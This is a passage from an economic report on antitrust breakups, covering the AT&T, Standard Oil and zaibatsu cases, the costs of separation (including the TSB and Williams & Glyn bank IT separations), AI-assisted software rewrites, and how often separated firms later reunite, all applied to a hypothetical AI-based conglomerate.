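A breakup might lower prices and still leave customers worse off if it damaged research. AT&T was a hard case in this respect, because its Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested what happened by counting American inventors' patents. They treated a field of technology as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared it with similar fields where Bell had received fewer. The estimated effect is

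(P_affected, after − P_affected, 1981) − (P_comparison, after − P_comparison, 1981)

where P is the number of patents a year and "after" means 1982 to 1990. They start the count in 1982 because AT&T agreed to the breakup that January and inventors may have reacted before it took effect.

Patenting in the two groups had followed the same trend since 1970. After the announcement, it rose 19 per cent in the affected fields relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies that had patented before accounted for about 63 per cent of the increase. Patents also spread across more kinds of technology within each field, which suggests that inventors were trying a wider range of approaches.

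Bell itself patented less after the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared its successors with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric whose patenting had resembled Bell's, and found a shortfall of 107 patents a year, or 24 per cent. The true drop may be smaller, because IBM makes up almost half of the mix and the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that led IBM to patent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline. Bell's most heavily cited patents increased by about 16 a year.

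One explanation for the overall increase is that a monopolist gains little from an invention that replaces something it already sells. Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded. A company without telephone revenue would not have had this reason to withhold it.

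Around the same time, American regulators loosened the rules on data services in 1980, software patents arrived in 1981, and a new patent court opened in 1982. Watzinger and Schnitzer removed software and data patents and still found an increase of 16 per cent. They also found that research spending at other telecommunications companies rose from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales in 1983, which makes it less likely that firms were merely filing more patents. These checks make a good case that the decree increased innovation, but they can't show how much of the increase came from changing who owned the local networks, because the same decree also imposed the equal-access rule.

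Foreign manufacturers captured some of the gains. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported. Ten years later it had a trade deficit of $2.6 billion in such equipment, as foreign companies sold into a market that Western Electric had once largely kept to itself. The deficit was a loss for national industrial policy, but not necessarily for telephone customers.

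Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect after the Standard Oil breakup, with patents in oil-related fields rising 15 per cent relative to comparison fields. This result is weaker because of how they identified those fields. Early patent records rarely name the owner, so they classed a field as oil-related if a patent from the 1930s had "oil" in its title or owner's name. Fields that had grown because of the car boom were more likely to meet that condition, so the measured rise may include growth that the breakup did not cause. They reply that it would be quite a coincidence for an unrelated shock to follow both breakups, but the spread of cars and of digital electronics were each large enough to raise patenting without a breakup.

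### Why the two sides disagree

Crandall disagrees with Kwoka and Valletti largely over who has to prove what. Crandall argues that litigation and restructuring are so expensive that a breakup must have substantial, measurable benefits to be worthwhile. Kwoka and Valletti ask whether enforcers can complete breakups without wrecking the companies or harming competition. They know of no attempted breakup of a dominant firm that proved impossible, and no obvious case where a breakup left a market less competitive.

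Both positions can be true, because weak data reveal few clear benefits and few clear harms. Crandall's null result for Standard Oil would look much the same if the breakup had moderately improved competition, and Kwoka and Valletti would have trouble spotting a breakup that did moderate damage. Crandall offers a possible example of such damage. Cinema prices rose after a 1948 ruling led the big film studios to separate from their theatres, though he admits that the arrival of television makes the effect hard to isolate.

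Van Loo (2020), in *In Defense of Breakups*, argues that scepticism about breakups as a remedy may help explain why the US government has not broken up a large company in recent decades. He would find it "perplexing" (quoted in Kwoka and Valletti) if the 1911 oil and tobacco cases still shaped opinion about divestiture. He has a point, because those decrees left the same large shareholders in charge of supposed competitors, and a modern enforcer could require a sale to an outside buyer or limit cross-ownership.

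A more recent British case is encouraging. In 2009 the competition authority decided that BAA should sell three of its seven airports, including two in London. The authority's later review found more passengers, lower operating costs, better service and more competitive landing charges. The new owners could profit by taking airlines from one another. The authority was assessing its own decision, however, so its findings deserve some caution.

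On balance, Crandall is right that nobody has shown that the 1911 breakups lowered prices. His case against the AT&T breakup is weaker, because it relies on a rule that the regulator had failed to put in place and leaves the equipment market largely unexplained. He also had no evidence on innovation comparable to the patent study, which appeared two decades after his paper.

### Smaller divestitures in merger cases

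Merger control provides a larger sample. Competition agencies often approve a merger on condition that the companies sell part of the combined business, and sometimes challenge a merger that has already closed. Kwoka and Valletti report 47 American cases against completed mergers since 2006. Only three began more than three years after the merger, so most of the companies had little time to integrate. In a later paper, *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (2025), Kwoka and Valletti acknowledge that divestitures at this stage often seem impractical.

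Some breakups have worked even years after the merger. In 2007, Magnesium Elektron bought its only rival in magnesium plates for photoengraving, and the Federal Trade Commission challenged the purchase more than five years later. Under the settlement, the company had to hand over what it had acquired, including designs, manufacturing technology, research records, contracts and customer lists. Both businesses continued to make the plates.

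The Federal Trade Commission's staff studied how much it matters which assets a company sells in *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), which covers 89 orders. For 50 of them, the staff interviewed the buyers of the divested assets, the merging companies, competitors and customers, and collected sales data. They counted an order as successful if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years. Every sale of a complete, running business met that standard. When companies sold only selected assets to settle objections to a planned merger between competitors, about 70 per cent of the orders succeeded.

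This was again an agency reviewing its own work. Its measure of success is also easier to meet than a breakup's would be, because a merger remedy is meant to preserve competition that existed until recently, while a breakup of a long-standing monopoly has to create some. Still, the difference between complete businesses and selected assets makes sense, because the buyer of a running business gets experienced staff and systems that already work together, but the buyer of selected assets has to supply whatever is missing.

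The example firm's divisions might not be complete businesses, even if they look like it. The delivery network has depots, vehicles and drivers, but if the shared model plans every route, a buyer who gets neither the model nor a working substitute has bought only selected assets. The same is true for a buyer of the lender if the model makes its credit decisions. This is an inference, since the mergers in the study involved no such model, but it suggests that an enforcer should ask whether each division could operate for a month without the rest of the firm.

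### Which lessons apply to a conglomerate

The breakups of American Tobacco and the British airports created direct competitors, with opposite results for customers. Standard Oil's successors mostly began as regional companies and entered one another's markets later. AT&T's breakup separated stages of supply but left each regional company with its local monopoly, so competition appeared in long-distance service and equipment.

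These cases are therefore most useful for judging two ways of splitting the example firm. Splitting the shop into several shops would resemble the American Tobacco breakup, and separating the assistant from the shop would resemble the AT&T breakup. None of the cases closely resembles separating the lender from the assistant.

The nearest parallel in Crandall's survey is a small case against the Kansas City Star, a newspaper company that also owned radio and television stations. The government alleged that it forced television advertisers to buy newspaper space too. The company settled in the late 1950s by agreeing to end such bundles and sell the stations. Its newspapers remained dominant. Between 1957 and 1961 their circulation fell from 348,000 to 339,000, while that of competing dailies fell from 47,000 to 43,000. This is weak evidence, because newspapers were closing or merging across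 the country as television grew, but it fits the expectation that separating unrelated businesses may leave the dominant one largely unchanged.

None of these firms had anything quite like a shared model. American Tobacco bought its leaf centrally, which complicated the split, but each successor could set up its own buying department. AT&T's decree spun off part of Bell Laboratories as a research company that the seven regional companies owned jointly. That is closer to a shared model, because all the owners could use the same research results, and they gave little away by sharing because they served different regions. The example firm's successors would start from a similar position, since a lender and a delivery network don't compete. Sharing would give more away if they entered each other's markets, and that entry is one of the main ways a conglomerate breakup could help customers.

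The cases are also an unusual sample. Crandall counted 423 monopolization cases that the US government won or settled by consent decree between 1890 and 1996. Only 63 ended in divestiture or dissolution. Of these, 43 involved firms that had coordinated with one another, often through a trade association that a court could simply dissolve, and 17 involved mergers. The other three, including AT&T, each involved a single firm that had done neither.

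Courts have tended to order breakups where the firm was easy to divide. Standard Oil was a holding company that owned separate companies, and AT&T already ran its local networks through separate operating companies. AT&T also agreed to its breakup, perhaps partly to escape an older decree that kept it out of the computer business. But in 1953 a judge refused to divide United Shoe Machinery into three, mainly because it made all its machines in one factory. He ordered changes to its leasing terms instead, and its market share fell from 85 to 62 per cent over the next ten years. Breaking up a firm built around a single shared asset would probably be harder than the record suggests.

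Delay creates a bias in the other direction. Cases take so long that markets often change before the remedy arrives, as the oil market did, and a breakup that comes after new rivals have appeared will seem to achieve little, even if an earlier one might have done more. For the example firm, though, the bias towards easily divided firms is the more serious problem, because all four divisions depend on a model that resembles United Shoe's factory more than Standard Oil's subsidiaries. One important difference from the factory is that a court could order the firm to copy the model.

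## What separation costs

A court could order the example firm to copy its model for each successor, but the divisions would still share customer accounts, payment systems, data centres and supplier contracts. Separating these would be a one-time cost. The successors may also cost more to run every year because they would have lost economies of scope.

An enforcer can estimate the one-off cost of separation from engineers' plans and the bills from earlier separations. Economists estimate the lasting loss either by working out from a firm's accounts what separate firms would have spent, or by comparing companies before and after they split.

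A modest lasting loss can outweigh a large one-off bill. Let S be the one-off cost, L the extra yearly cost just after separation, r the yearly discount rate, at which future money counts for less, and d the rate at which the extra cost fades as the successors adapt. The total in today's money is

S + L / (r + d)

The total cost of separation can depend more on how long the successors' extra spending lasts than on how large it is at first. Suppose the example firm spends £10 billion a year, separation costs £1 billion, and the successors together spend 4 per cent more than the firm did. With a discount rate of 8 per cent, the extra £400 million a year adds £5 billion to the cost if it never fades, but only about £1.1 billion if it fades by 30 per cent a year.

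### The dispute over the Bell System

Before AT&T's breakup, the economists David Evans and James Heckman tried to estimate the lasting loss for the US Justice Department. They fitted a formula to the Bell System's accounts for 1947 to 1977. It related Bell's total cost to the prices of capital, labour and materials, to an index of technology, and to Bell's two outputs, local calls (q₁) and long-distance calls (q₂). They then asked whether two firms could have supplied the same calls for less. If one firm takes a share θ of the local calls and a share ω of the long-distance calls, keeping Bell whole is cheaper when

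C(q₁, q₂) < C(θq₁, ωq₂) + C((1 − θ)q₁, (1 − ω)q₂)

The earlier condition for economies of scope is the case where one firm carries all the local calls and the other all the long-distance calls.

For 1961, Evans and Heckman estimated that two firms would have been 8 to 25 per cent cheaper than one, depending on the split, though none of these savings was statistically significant. Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, used the same type of formula and found that two firms would have cost 15 to 34 per cent more. Evans and Heckman had drawn their cost curve through the middle of Bell's yearly costs, while Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi drew theirs along the lower edge because they thought a cost curve should describe an efficient firm. In all 20 years they compared, the two teams disagreed about whether a split would have raised or lowered costs.

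Evans and Heckman replied that their critics had also changed the data and the constraints, and that similar models gave similar results under either method. But they conceded that the Bell data were "fragile" and gave no clear answer without extra assumptions. They had only 31 yearly observations from which to estimate 21 coefficients, and they had got down to 21 only by imposing restrictions from economic theory that their own statistical tests rejected. They thought this weakness hurt AT&T's case more than the government's, because AT&T claimed that a single firm was cheaper and so had to prove it.

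Later research did not settle the matter. In *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry*, Beresteanu recounts that another economist reversed Evans and Heckman's result by choosing a different formula, and that two studies of local telephone companies contradicted each other. Beresteanu also proved that researchers cannot measure economies of scope without data on firms that supply only one of the products. If every firm in the data supplies both, two formulas can fit the accounts equally well but give different estimates of what a specialised firm would spend, which is why studies keep reaching conflicting results.

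An enforcer would be better placed with the example firm, because it could compare the firm's divisions with ordinary lenders, shops and delivery companies, whose costs are observable. The comparison would still be rough, because those companies differ from the divisions in size and methods. But if the firm's economists produce a single figure from the firm's own accounts, the enforcer should ask how much it changes under another reasonable formula.

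### Electricity companies before and after separation

Electricity provides better evidence, because many American utilities sold their power stations in the 1990s and early 2000s and kept their networks. Estimates that ignore those sales vary about as much as the Bell dispute would suggest. *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures* (Triebs and Pollitt, 2015) cites one study that put the saving from combining generation with networks at 42 per cent of costs for an average-sized utility in 1989, and another that put it at 4.3 to 9.7 per cent in 2001. *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) found a saving of 14 per cent for the median European utility that combined generation with transmission, and more for larger ones.

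Triebs and Pollitt point out that the two American studies had no data on power stations after utilities had sold them, so the researchers had to extrapolate. The 42 per cent figure also predates modern computer systems for coordinating independent companies. In the study with the lower estimates, the loss depended heavily on which stations the utility sold. It was largest for nuclear stations, while a utility that kept those and sold its fossil-fuel and hydroelectric stations had no significant loss.

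In *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution*, Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt (2008) studied the effects of actual sales on 73 utilities' distribution businesses, which deliver power to homes and companies, from 1994 to 2003. They measured each business's efficiency by comparing its costs with those of the best performers. Twenty-eight of the utilities sold most of their power stations. State authorities ordered eight of these utilities to sell, while the other twenty sold by choice or as part of a bargain with a regulator. The distribution businesses of those twenty became no less efficient. At the eight that were ordered to sell, distribution efficiency held up for a year and then fell by about 20 per cent.

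That 20 per cent is probably too high, because it comes from comparing the eight businesses with their own earlier performance. When Kwoka and colleagues compared them with utilities that had kept their power stations, the fall was only about 4 per cent and could have been due to chance. A later version of the study, which Triebs and Pollitt cite, found a statistically significant fall of 0.055 points on the same scale. Some of the fall may also be an accounting effect, because regulators often let utilities move costs from generation to distribution during these reforms. Distribution would then look less efficient even if nobody had wasted any money.

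Triebs and Pollitt dealt with this by studying generation, transmission and distribution together, at 138 utilities between 1994 and 2006. Depending on what they assumed about the technology, the combined effect of separation and new competition ranged from a loss of $16 million, less than 0.01 per cent of the separated businesses' costs, to a gain of $24 billion. The gain is much less certain, partly because power stations stopped filing public accounts once utilities sold them, so Triebs and Pollitt had to infer the stations' costs from what distributors paid for electricity. They also found that costs often rose at first and fell later as companies adapted, which means that d in the formula above was well above zero.

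Some of these gains were also possible without separation. Triebs and Pollitt cite research by Bushnell and Wolfram, who found that power stations used fuel about 2 per cent more efficiently after a change of owner. Stations that stayed with their utilities improved by about as much when regulators gave the utilities stronger incentives to cut costs.

Ordering utilities to separate probably raised some costs for a few years, but there is little sign of a large permanent loss. This evidence applies only partly to the example firm. A network can buy the same electricity from a power station it no longer owns, but the lender may find it harder to keep buying the shop's data. Any loss of model quality would add to the other costs of separation.

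### Companies that chose to split

Research on voluntary spin-offs is more favourable to breakups. In *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs*, Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (2002) examined whether 160 American divisions invested more sensibly after they became independent companies between 1981 and 1996. They measured a division's investment opportunities by the ratio of market value to book value of assets for companies in its industry. A high ratio suggests that investors see good prospects in that industry.

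After the spin-offs, businesses in promising industries invested more relative to their competitors, and those in industries with poor prospects invested less. The change came mainly from divisions in a different line of business from their parent, as in a conglomerate. One explanation is that headquarters had been spreading money across divisions for internal political reasons. If so, common ownership had been misdirecting investment, and ending it would offset part of the losses from separation.

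But companies that choose to split are a favourable sample, as Gertner and colleagues acknowledge. A company is most likely to spin off a division when keeping it has worked badly, and it can drop the plan if the separation looks too expensive. An enforcer targets a firm because it dominates a market, and the firm may dominate because its divisions work well together. Gertner and colleagues also left out financial companies and complicated transactions, so their sample contains nothing like the example firm's lender.

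*Spin-offs, divestitures, and conglomerate investment* (2006) addresses the selection problem. The researchers compared companies that had split up against a control group, and corrected for market values being a noisy measure of investment opportunities. They then found no evidence that splitting had improved investment. The electricity results are consistent with this, since utilities that sold willingly had no measurable losses, while those ordered to sell apparently did. Voluntary spin-offs are therefore a poor guide to the losses from a forced breakup, though they show that a conglomerate's internal efficiencies can be smaller than its managers believe.

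### Two British banks

One-off costs are easier to see because they appear in a company's accounts. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission required two British banks, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), to divest branch networks as a condition of approving their government rescues. Both networks depended on their parent banks' computer systems.

| | TSB, from Lloyds | Williams & Glyn, from RBS |
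|---|---|---|
| Size | About 5.2 million customers | About 300 branches and 1.6 million customers |
| Duration | Independent in June 2014, off Lloyds' systems in April 2018 | Ordered in 2009, abandoned in 2017 |
| Reported cost | £330 million from the failed migration, then £48.65 million in fines | £1.8 billion on the attempted sale, then £835 million on substitute measures |
| Point of failure | New systems failed once all customers used them | RBS gave up on copying its systems, then found no buyer |

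TSB became independent without systems of its own. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the banking supervisor fined TSB, says the bank could rent Lloyds' systems for up to ten years, move to new ones, or have another supplier run a copy of Lloyds'. Renting gave TSB a stable service but left it dependent on a competitor for changes to its own products. In March 2015, nine months after the separation, the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB. A main aim of the takeover, which ended TSB's brief independence, was to move TSB onto a version of Sabadell's own platform.

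Sabadell aimed to finish the move by the end of 2017. TSB later admitted that this date was "deliberately ambitious" and that it had known very little when the date was set. After delays, TSB moved most of its customers at once in April 2018 and had no practical way to reverse the move. TSB (2019) says that every account transferred "to the penny", but up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some of them for several weeks (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*). TSB took until December to fix everything (Fitzsimons, 2022, *TSB hit with £48m fine over historic IT fiasco*).

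The data had moved intact, but the systems around it failed. TSB's two data centres were supposed to be identical, but some of their settings differed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. A few weeks before the move, its IT staff accepted a proposal from Sabadell's technology subsidiary to test only one. They did not record the decision or take it to senior management. Nine rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees did not reveal the fault. TSB also had no separate environment for this kind of test, according to Tech Monitor's report on an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May. It had to test on equipment that was already serving customers, which limited how heavy a load it could test.

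The separation order did not require TSB to move in 2018, since TSB could have stayed on Lloyds' systems until 2024. Its losses are therefore better evidence of the cost of a rushed migration than of the unavoidable cost of separation. IBM, quoted in Computer Weekly, described a safer method it had used with another financial company. That company ran several trial migrations, reversing each one and fixing what had gone wrong, then let in staff and small groups of customers before everybody else. A short court deadline for a breakup would make these precautions harder to take.

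RBS tried to give Williams & Glyn a copy of its own systems before separating it. The business had not recently operated as a separate bank, because RBS had absorbed it in the mid-1980s. In 2013 RBS gave IBM and a subsidiary of Infosys a €300 million contract to adapt and run the new platform, according to FinTech Futures' *RBS scraps Williams & Glyn banking platform plans, writes off £345m*. RBS missed its 2015 target for launching the bank. In August 2016 it stopped work on the "cloned banking platform", as Retail Banker International reported, because the board thought the remaining risks and costs were too high. By then RBS had spent more than £1 billion on the IT system.

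It then looked for a buyer. Santander and the owner of Clydesdale Bank both showed interest, but neither bought it. The Herald put the total cost of the attempt at £1.8 billion, or over £1,100 for each customer Williams & Glyn would have had. In 2017 the European Commission let RBS keep the branches in exchange for an £835 million package, which included £425 million for a fund to support competing banks and financial technology companies, and £350 million to help smaller banks persuade Williams & Glyn's business customers to switch. RBS took the branches back into its main business and cut almost 800 jobs.

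RBS completed the four other sales that the Commission had required, according to International Business Times UK's *HM Treasury proposal could exempt RBS from its EU obligation*. The trouble was therefore specific to this sale. RBS had less reason than an outside buyer to make the new competitor succeed, so an enforcer should not treat its bill as the lowest possible price. Still, copying a bank's systems is much harder than copying a file. RBS owned the original system, had several years and hired experienced contractors, but it could not produce a working copy at a cost it would accept.

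### Whether AI has made separation cheap

Both banks did this work before AI could write large programs. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust lawyer who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues that the old excuses no longer hold. Google claims that separating its advertising systems would be extremely hard, but it also advertises how well its Gemini models rewrite software. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Kshirsagar asked why the separation should then take so long. He mostly blames enforcers for not hiring enough engineers to challenge Google's account. The example firm would find Google's claim even harder to defend, because it would have to argue that AI can run its businesses but can't reorganise their software.

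Two rewrites from 2026 support him on the cost of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to convert Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and said the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

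These are large savings, but a rewrite is easier than a separation. The new program should do what the old one did, so engineers can compare the two. Separating the lender from the shop means changing what the software does. Somebody has to decide which company keeps a joint customer's login, and what the lender's software should do when it needs a purchase record the lender no longer has a right to see. Sumner and GitHub's engineers also wanted their projects to succeed.

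Cheap code also lowers only part of the bill. If writing software accounts for a share s of the one-off cost, and AI makes that part k times cheaper, the remaining fraction of the cost is

1 − s + s/k

If s, the share of the cost that can be reduced, is 40 per cent and that share falls tenfold, separation still costs 64 per cent of what it did before. The 40 per cent and the tenfold saving are illustrative, but the TSB case suggests that the remaining share can be large. The main fault in that case was in the settings of two data centres, and rewriting the banking software would not have removed it.

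Moving live data is one of the remaining problems. Customers keep paying bills and taking out loans during the move, so the old and new records have to stay consistent until the old system can shut down. If the new system then fails, going back to the old one means recovering every transaction made since. Security is another problem, because each successor needs its own access controls and fraud checks while its staff are still learning the systems. At TSB, fraud attacks surged after the migration as criminals took advantage of the confusion.

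Contracts can delay a separation even when the software works. The successors may need new agreements with cloud providers, payment networks and software suppliers, which have no duty to act quickly. Before TSB's migration, Sabadell's technology subsidiary collected assurances from its own suppliers that they were ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that some of these assurances were statements of intention with caveats, and that TSB had not checked whether anyone had examined them critically.

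AI could help with much of this too. A coding agent could compare the settings of two data centres line by line, simulate millions of customers logging in, or search thousands of contracts for clauses that forbid a transfer. TSB's fault looks like one that comparing the settings would catch, if someone asked for the comparison. Such savings are plausible, but the two rewrites don't measure them, and neither divided a business with millions of customers between two owners.

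An enforcer could make its own estimate rather than accept the firm's or the optimists'. It could have independent engineers use current AI tools to build a copy of the lender's systems, cut the copy off from the other divisions, and run a simulated month of business through it at full load. The trial would show which services the lender still needs from the rest of the firm, and the cost of replacing them would be a much better guide to S than the cost of rewriting the code.

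## How often separated firms came back together

Most of the money and effort spent on a separation is wasted if the successors soon return to common control. In one well-known reunion, Exxon and Mobil, both successors of Standard Oil, merged in 1999. In another, SBC, one of the seven regional companies that AT&T gave up in 1984, later bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and took the AT&T name.

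### Ten separations and their outcomes

The table lists ten well-known separations that governments ordered or negotiated. A large reunion is one that brought a substantial part of the original business back together.

| Firm and year of separation | First large reunion | Route | Share reunited | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Securities, railways (1904) | 1970 | Merger | Both main railways | Laws of 1920 and 1940 let a rail regulator approve mergers |
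| Standard Oil (1911) | 1999 | Merger | About half, by value in 1911 | None |
| American Tobacco (1911) | 2015 | Series of mergers | About 65% of the cigarette output that the decree divided | None |
| United Aircraft and Transport, aircraft makers and airline (1934) | None | | | |
| US utility holding companies (mostly 1940s) | None of the old groups | | | Congress repealed the 1935 law in 2005 |
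| Japan's zaibatsu, family-run conglomerates (1945–50) | Early 1950s | Cross-shareholding and bank loans | Most of the largest groups, but without a single owner | Looser limits on companies owning each other's shares |
| Alcoa and Aluminium Limited (1950) | None | | | |
| IG Farben, chemicals (1952) | None | | | |
| Du Pont and General Motors (1961) | None | | | |
| AT&T's Bell System (1984) | 1997 | Series of mergers | Four of seven regional companies and the long-distance business by 2006 | Telecommunications Act of 1996 |

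The number of reunions depends on the definition. The stricter definition requires a single owner to control about half or more of the original business. The looser one also counts coordination among companies that together make up that share, whether through the same controlling shareholders, a common council or agreements on prices.

| Definition | Within 25 years | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
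| Common ownership or working coordination | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Only the Bell companies returned to common ownership within 25 years. Coordination resumed much sooner, and in three of the old American cases it never really stopped, because the same people received shares in all the successors. After the Northern Securities ruling, the same investors still controlled both railways, which still jointly owned a third railway. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Tobacco, Liggett & Myers and Reynolds, all once parts of the tobacco trust, for conspiring to monopolize the cigarette trade.

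IG Farben is a borderline case. The Allies split it after the Second World War, mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. In 1969 the European Commission fined all three for raising dye prices together, but dyes were only one of their businesses, and the Commission also fined producers from four other countries. Counting IG Farben as a reunion would raise the looser rate to six in ten.

The Alcoa case suggests courts can deal with shared ownership. Alcoa had spun off its foreign business as Aluminium Limited, later Alcan, but the same few investors controlled both. In 1950 a judge ordered them to sell their shares in one company or the other. The two became real competitors. Alcoa tried to buy Alcan in 2007, but the mining company Rio Tinto outbid it.

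These rates are rough because they come from ten famous cases, which may have unusual outcomes. They also depend on what counts as a reunion. If one owner had to end up with three-quarters of the original business, only Northern Securities would count.

### Why a late reunion is weak evidence of failure

A breakup can do most of its good before the successors merge. If it benefits customers by the same amount every year and r is the yearly discount rate, a separation that lasts T years delivers this share of the value of a permanent one:

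1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, keeping firms apart for 22 years delivers 82 per cent of the value of a permanent separation, while five years delivers only 32 per cent. The one-off cost of separating them is the same in both cases. The zaibatsu's quick regrouping is therefore much stronger evidence against a breakup than the merger of Exxon and Mobil after 88 years apart.

Markets also changed between the break-ups and the mergers. In 1911 Standard Oil had 64 per cent of American refining. In 1999 Exxon and Mobil competed with Shell, BP and several state-owned oil companies, and the Federal Trade Commission made them sell 2,431 petrol stations before they merged. When AT&T and BellSouth combined in 2006, many customers could get telephone service from a cable company or use only a mobile phone. The FCC (2006), the American telecoms regulator, still found a problem in a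 small number of buildings where the two were the only carriers with direct connections, but this was much narrower than AT&T's former control of nearly all local exchanges.

A late reunion counts against a breakup if the merged company regains the power that the original firm abused, or if the successors never competed while they were apart. The second is a real concern in the Bell case.

### The Bell mergers, one approval at a time

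The seven regional companies each had their own territory, so they took few local customers from one another. The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 replaced the 1984 decree's restrictions on them with new rules. Congress hoped local companies would enter one another's territories.

Instead, the Baby Bells began to merge. On 1 April 1996, Texas-based SBC announced that it would buy California's Pacific Telesis for about $17 billion (RCR Wireless, *SBC and PacTel Enter First Merger of Baby Bells*). By November the Justice Department had concluded that the deal did not violate antitrust law (Gregson, 1996, *Baby Bell Mergers Move Toward Their Completion*). The FCC also had to approve the deal. It reasoned that the two companies had no plans to compete with each other and that many other companies might enter their markets, according to *Understanding the Urge to Merge in the Telecommunications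 Industry*, an account by the advocacy group FreedomWorks.

Bell Atlantic's purchase of NYNEX, which the FCC approved with conditions in 1997, was harder to justify. The two companies served neighboring territories, and the FCC found fewer potential competitors in the markets it was concerned about, including New York City.

In May 1998 SBC agreed to buy Ameritech, which served the area around the Great Lakes. The Justice Department objected only to the companies' overlapping mobile service in seventeen areas of Illinois, Indiana and Missouri, and settled for divestitures there. Others worried about competition in local service. The law firm WilmerHale noted that Ameritech had planned to offer local service in St. Louis, which was SBC's territory, until the two agreed to merge. Regulators would also lose a benchmark, because they judged each Bell company's treatment of rivals partly by comparing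 it with the other Bell companies' treatment of theirs.

The FCC negotiated a list of conditions and approved the merger in October 1999. SBC would have to pay up to $1.125 billion over three years if its service to competitors fell short, according to the FCC's summary. CompTel (1999), a trade association of competing carriers, objected that many of the conditions only required SBC to obey existing law, and that the others were too weak to reduce the harm to competition much. SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic, by then called Verizon, kept most of the Northeast.

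Each approval looked more reasonable than the whole series. If any two of n regional companies might one day compete, the number of possible rivalries is

n(n − 1)/2

Seven companies have 21 rivalries, counting one for each pair. The four mergers between regional companies cut that number to 15, 10, 6 and finally 3. Each merger removed fewer rivalries than the one before, but a larger fraction of those that remained. An agency that examines each merger in isolation will probably miss this pattern.

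Customers later sued the regional companies, alleging that they had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. Whatever the reason, the lack of competition between the companies made their mergers easier to approve. The example firm's successors would not compete at first either, so their mergers would also be easier to approve.

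### How the zaibatsu regrouped

Japan's zaibatsu are closer to the example firm, because each spanned many industries. A family owned a holding company, which controlled mines, shipyards, banks, insurers and a trading company. *Whither the Keiretsu, Japan's Business Networks?* (Lincoln and Shimotani, 2009) reports that the three largest zaibatsu, Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo, controlled 12 per cent of Japan's corporate capital in 1937 and 23 per cent by the end of the war.

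The American occupation broke up Japan's zaibatsu more thoroughly than any American court has broken up a firm. It dissolved the holding companies and banned new ones, took the families' shares, and removed the senior managers. *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) cites an estimate that the authorities took over shares worth more than 40 per cent of all corporate assets in Japan. Employees and local residents bought over half of the shares the authorities resold. By 1949–50, individuals owned about 70 per cent of all shares.

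But the occupation left the zaibatsu banks almost untouched. It considered breaking them up in 1948, but by then American officials were more worried about communism. Personal ties also survived. *The Transformation Process from Zaibatsu to New Enterprise Group* (Hirai, 1997) reports that Mitsubishi's holding company tried to keep its committees of senior managers going informally while it was being dissolved.

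The new owners soon began to sell their shares, and some companies became targets of hostile takeovers. Former members of the same zaibatsu protected themselves by buying small stakes in one another, especially after the occupation ended in 1952. If 20 companies each own 2 per cent of every other company in the group, together they hold 19 × 2 = 38 per cent of each one. The law capped any one bank's stake in a company at 10 per cent and later at 5 per cent, but this did little to limit the group's combined stake.

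The resulting groups, called keiretsu, had no common owner. The presidents of the main companies usually met every month, and the group's bank lent to members and placed its people on their boards. When the carmaker Mazda got into trouble in the 1970s, Sumitomo Bank lent it more money, sent in managers, persuaded other members to keep their Mazda shares and negotiated cheaper steel. Multinational Monitor (1983) judged that Mitsui had been much less successful than Mitsubishi or Sumitomo in reuniting its companies.

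It is less clear whether the regrouping hurt customers. Lincoln and Shimotani report that companies in the keiretsu were less profitable and grew more slowly than independent ones, which would be surprising if the groups had colluded to gain monopoly power, as early researchers suspected. Each group also tended to have one large company in every major industry, so the groups competed with one another. The harm probably came from propping up weak companies. Research that Lincoln and Shimotani describe found that membership helped weak companies at the expense of strong ones, and critics in the 1990s blamed such rescues for keeping failing companies alive.

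The ties weakened in the 1990s and early 2000s. Banks from different groups merged, and a new accounting rule made companies report shareholdings at market value, which gave banks a reason to sell theirs. Japan legalized holding companies again in 1997, but the old zaibatsu did not return. Whether the companies still gained anything from reuniting evidently mattered more than whether the law allowed it.

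### Rules that kept business groups apart

Hamdani and colleagues compare Japan with the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, South Korea after its 1997–98 financial crisis, and Israel in the 2010s. All four governments tried to limit business groups, in which one owner controls many companies, often through several layers of part-owned subsidiaries.

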